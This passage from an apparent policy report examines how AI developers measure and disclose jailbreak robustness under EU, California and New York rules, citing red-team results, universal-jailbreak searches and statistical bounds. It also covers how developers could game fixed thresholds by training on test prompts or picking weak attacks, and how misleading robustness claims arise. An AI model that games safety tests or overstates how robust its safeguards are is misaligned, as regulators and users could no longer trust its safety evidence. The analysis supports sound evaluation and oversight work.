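Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much of what a misuse safety case covers. A single incident must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. For weapons, the model must give expert-level assistance. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight", so the definition seems to exclude a criminal who directs a jailbroken model step by step.

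The law sets a stricter baseline than the uplift calculations that compare a model with its rivals. It excludes harm from information that the public could find in similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is also an AI model of this kind. A company therefore cannot dismiss a risk on the grounds that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer.

SB 53 also bans companies from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that sincerely mistook ten campaigns for 5,000 independent trials would still have to show that the mistake was reasonable. The law does not define "misleading", so it is unclear whether "our safeguards block 99% of attacks" would break the rule if the figure was accurate but applied only to single attempts.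 According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, whose final version the governor signed in March 2026, also requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles the same topics. It has the same rule on misleading statements, with the same exception. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law also lets a new state office make rules, so more specific requirements could follow (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

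| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Justified judgement | Description and summary of results | Detailed description and summary of results |
| Number required for robustness | No | No | No |
| Evidence the company withholds from the public | Goes to the AI Office in the Model Report | Company keeps redacted material for five years | Company keeps redacted material for five years |
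| Maximum penalty for misleading information | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million. The state penalties are too small to deter such a company by themselves, although a public finding that it had misled people about catastrophic risk might damage it more than the fine would.

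The ban on misleading statements could also lead companies to disclose less. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* includes the objection that silence is the safest way to comply. The law limits this by requiring a summary of every assessment, but a company can still leave out figures that someone might later call misleading. A lawyer might well prefer "our safeguards performed strongly in external testing" to an upper bound stated with its assumptions, although the bound is far more informative.

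Both state laws give companies another reason to avoid numbers. A company must comply with its own published framework, and in New York it can be penalised if it does not. A result of 2% would violate a commitment to keep the attack success rate below 1%, while a company that committed only to "robust safeguards" could argue about what that means.

### What companies have disclosed

Companies published few usable figures before these laws applied. Kaur reviewed nine disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the latest from May 2025. Only one result included exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials, presumably the Claude 2 result discussed earlier (4 of 328 prompts). None of the nine disclosures gave the information on related prompts needed to calculate a reliable bound. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it does not cover anything published under the new laws.

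Four statements about Anthropic's Claude Fable models show what has improved since then and what is still missing. The two about Fable 5 are that the bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours and that the classifier blocked a known technique "in over 99% of cases". The other two, from the Fable 5.1 system card, are that Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak in 74 hours and that Gray Swan got two useful answers to 200 questions. The table marks which parts of a complete claim each statement includes.

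| Part of the claim | Bug bounty | "Over 99% of cases" | Trajectory Labs | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and date | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attack process | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Budget | Total hours | No | Hours and requests | Number of questions |
| Event counted | Universal jailbreak | Unclear | Universal jailbreak | Useful answer |
| Number and confidence level | Number only | Number only | Number only | Number only |
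| Link to real attackers | No | No | No | No |

The documents behind these statements may fill some of the gaps, but people usually quote the short version. All of the statements concern one company, so they do not show how other developers word their claims.

The "over 99%" figure is the hardest to interpret. It could mean that 99% of attempts failed, or that the technique failed completely on 99% of harmful requests, which would be a much stronger claim. The Gray Swan result is the easiest to use because it gives both counts, two of 200. If the 200 questions were independent draws from a larger pool, the 95% upper bound is 3.1%.

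The Trajectory Labs result could be rewritten to say only what the evidence supports:

> For our September 2026 system card, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5.1, sent more than 6,500 requests, and found no universal jailbreak. If testers like these find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, we are 95% confident that the rate is below one per 25 hours of work. The testers also reported 11 candidate breaks. We reviewed them and decided that the model had given only help our policy allows. In four of the 11, the testers got a working exploit after adding a second, less capable model. We expect such models would get comparable results alone, but have not shown this by testing. The result does not cover more skilled attackers or later versions of the model.

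The rewritten statement is much less reassuring, since 25 hours is about three working days. It also shows that the company, not the outside testers, decided that the 11 candidate breaks did not count.

Companies can also claim too little. According to Kaur, a clean run on AdvBench can support a stronger claim about harms as common as 1% than any in the system cards of the time.

### A template for reporting

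Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which a developer would fill in for each model and each category of harm before using a clean result in a safety case. The fields fall into five groups:

1. **The test.** The developer names the harm and the kind of attacker, says whether the prompts were fixed or adaptive, and defines a trial.
2. **The counts.** These are the exact number of trials, harmful outcomes and responses per prompt, with an estimate of how closely related the prompts were.
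3. **The statistics.** The developer gives an upper bound, a second bound adjusted for related prompts, and the smallest difference the test was designed to detect, chosen in advance.
4. **The strength of the evidence.** The developer reports how often the same procedure finds harm in a model known to be unsafe and in an acceptable one, and calculates how far the result should change a reader's mind.
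5. **The reach of the claim.** The developer states the strongest claim the test supports, how the prompts differ from real use, and how the model did on rewordings and unfamiliar attacks. If the harm may be too rare for any feasible test to rule out, the developer has to say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

The sentence about Gray Swan's 200 questions covers only a few of these fields. It leaves out, for example, the number of attempts per question.

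Kaur says that filling in the template mostly means reporting data that laboratories already have. Laboratories do have the counts, but not the rate for an acceptable model or the comparison with real attack prompts, so some fields would have to contain a rough limit or "unknown". Those entries would still be useful, because readers would at least know what the developer had not measured.

The template also has gaps. It has no fields for the grader's error rate, the system's version, or the date of the test. It also has no field for how many hours or how much money the attackers had, which a cost threshold would require. With these added, it would cover most of a complete robustness claim.

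### Whether rules should set a number

A regulator could go further and require, for example, an attack success rate below 1% under a standard test. One argument for this is that it would make companies' results easier to compare. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it found that companies' voluntary reports were not consistent enough and called for "standardized, and objective reporting". The law still lets each company choose its own measures. GovAI has similarly complained that there is no common way to compare safeguards.

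The other main argument is accountability, since a company that has to stay below 1% cannot decide after seeing its results that 3% is acceptable. For this reason, Kaur wants companies to register their criteria before testing, and argues that a minimum sample size can be calculated directly from a stated tolerance for risk. FAR.AI's minimum standard already does something similar by setting a bar that every model should pass.

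*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Schuett, Williams and colleagues, 2024) argues that estimates of a model's risk are too unreliable to determine whether a company should release it. The paper responds to draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, which recommended comparing the estimated risk with a threshold before making that decision. Schuett and colleagues prefer capability thresholds, under which a company can release a model if it lacks certain dangerous abilities or has adequate safeguards. They consider risk thresholds more principled but think companies can measure capabilities more reliably. They would use risk thresholds mainly to help set the capability thresholds.

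Their objection is strong against a limit on expected deaths, since estimates of the number of attackers alone can differ enormously. It is weaker against a limit on attack success, which testers can measure. Capability thresholds do not avoid the problem either, because once a model has the dangerous ability, someone has to decide how robust its safeguards must be to count as "adequate".

The greater danger with a limit on attack success is that developers could game it. Under a rule that required a rate below 5%, the defence MetaSecAlign would have passed against fixed attacks but failed against those that Nasr and colleagues adapted to it, so the result would depend on who chose the attacks. Developers could also train their safeguards on the standard test. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep the test prompts secret, which would prevent direct training on them. Developers could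 still choose a weak attack method, so the rule would have to specify the attackers as well as the limit.

A numerical rule can also make it easier to pass with a small test. Suppose the true success rate is 2% and the rule requires a measured rate below 1%. A developer who makes only 20 attempts has a 67% chance of seeing no successes and passing. The regulator can prevent this by applying the limit to the 95% upper confidence bound. With no successes, that bound is 14% after 20 attempts and still 1.5% after 200, so the developer needs a larger test to pass.

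But this version of the rule will reject many good systems. With 1,000 attempts, a developer can have at most four successes and still show a bound below 1%. A system with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only 44% of the time. Near the limit, the result depends heavily on luck and sample size. Developers would want to repeat the test until they passed, so the regulator would need to see the results of every test.

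For very rare harms, no feasible test could show compliance, so companies would have to ignore such a rule or satisfy it only on paper.

These objections do not apply to a rule that requires companies to report an upper bound on the attack success rate, along with the attack process, budget and grader's errors, but sets no pass mark. Such a rule would make results easier to compare and give regulators something definite to check. A fixed limit is easier to defend as a minimum standard for catching very weak safeguards, because a system on which 30% of attacks succeed will fail it under almost any reasonable test.

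### Confidential filings and outside review

Detailed figures can also help attackers. If a company reports that its safeguards fail on 0.5% of biology requests and 6% of cyber requests, it tells attackers where to start. The prompts that nearly worked would be even more useful to them. Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend that companies report some information, including their estimates of misuse risk, directly to the government when publishing it could cause harm.

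The EU's code largely follows this approach. The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company can remove details if publishing them would weaken its safeguards or reveal trade secrets.

The state laws require much less. Companies must send California and New York confidential summaries of the risk from using their models internally, but they don't have to send the evidence on misuse by customers. They can redact their public documents to protect public safety or trade secrets, as long as they describe the kind of information they removed and why. A company could therefore publish "no universal jailbreak found" and withhold the details of the test. It also would not have to report a newly discovered universal jailbreak as a safety incident if nobody had used it to cause serious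 harm.

A confidential filing is useful only if the people who read it can check it. The EU's code normally requires independent outside testers. They need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards to confirm that their methods can draw out the dangerous ability. The AI Office receives their reports along with the company's own, so if outside testers count 11 breaks and the company counts none, it can see both figures. Companies may not retaliate against outside testers for publishing what they find after release.

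The European Commission can also run its own tests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request as much access as the company's employees have, including to the model's weights, and to make the company switch off any logging that would record the tests. Without logs, gaming the tests is harder because the company cannot patch its safeguards against prompts it has never seen. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

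It is unclear whether the AI Office has enough people to do this. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain found that the office's planned staffing and budget looked inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

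Confidentiality also prevents customers and independent researchers from checking the evidence. A company can reduce this problem by publishing the upper bound, the kind of attackers, their budget and the grader's error rate, none of which reveals how to get past the safeguards. It can give the regulator the successful prompts, the near misses and the breakdown by subject.
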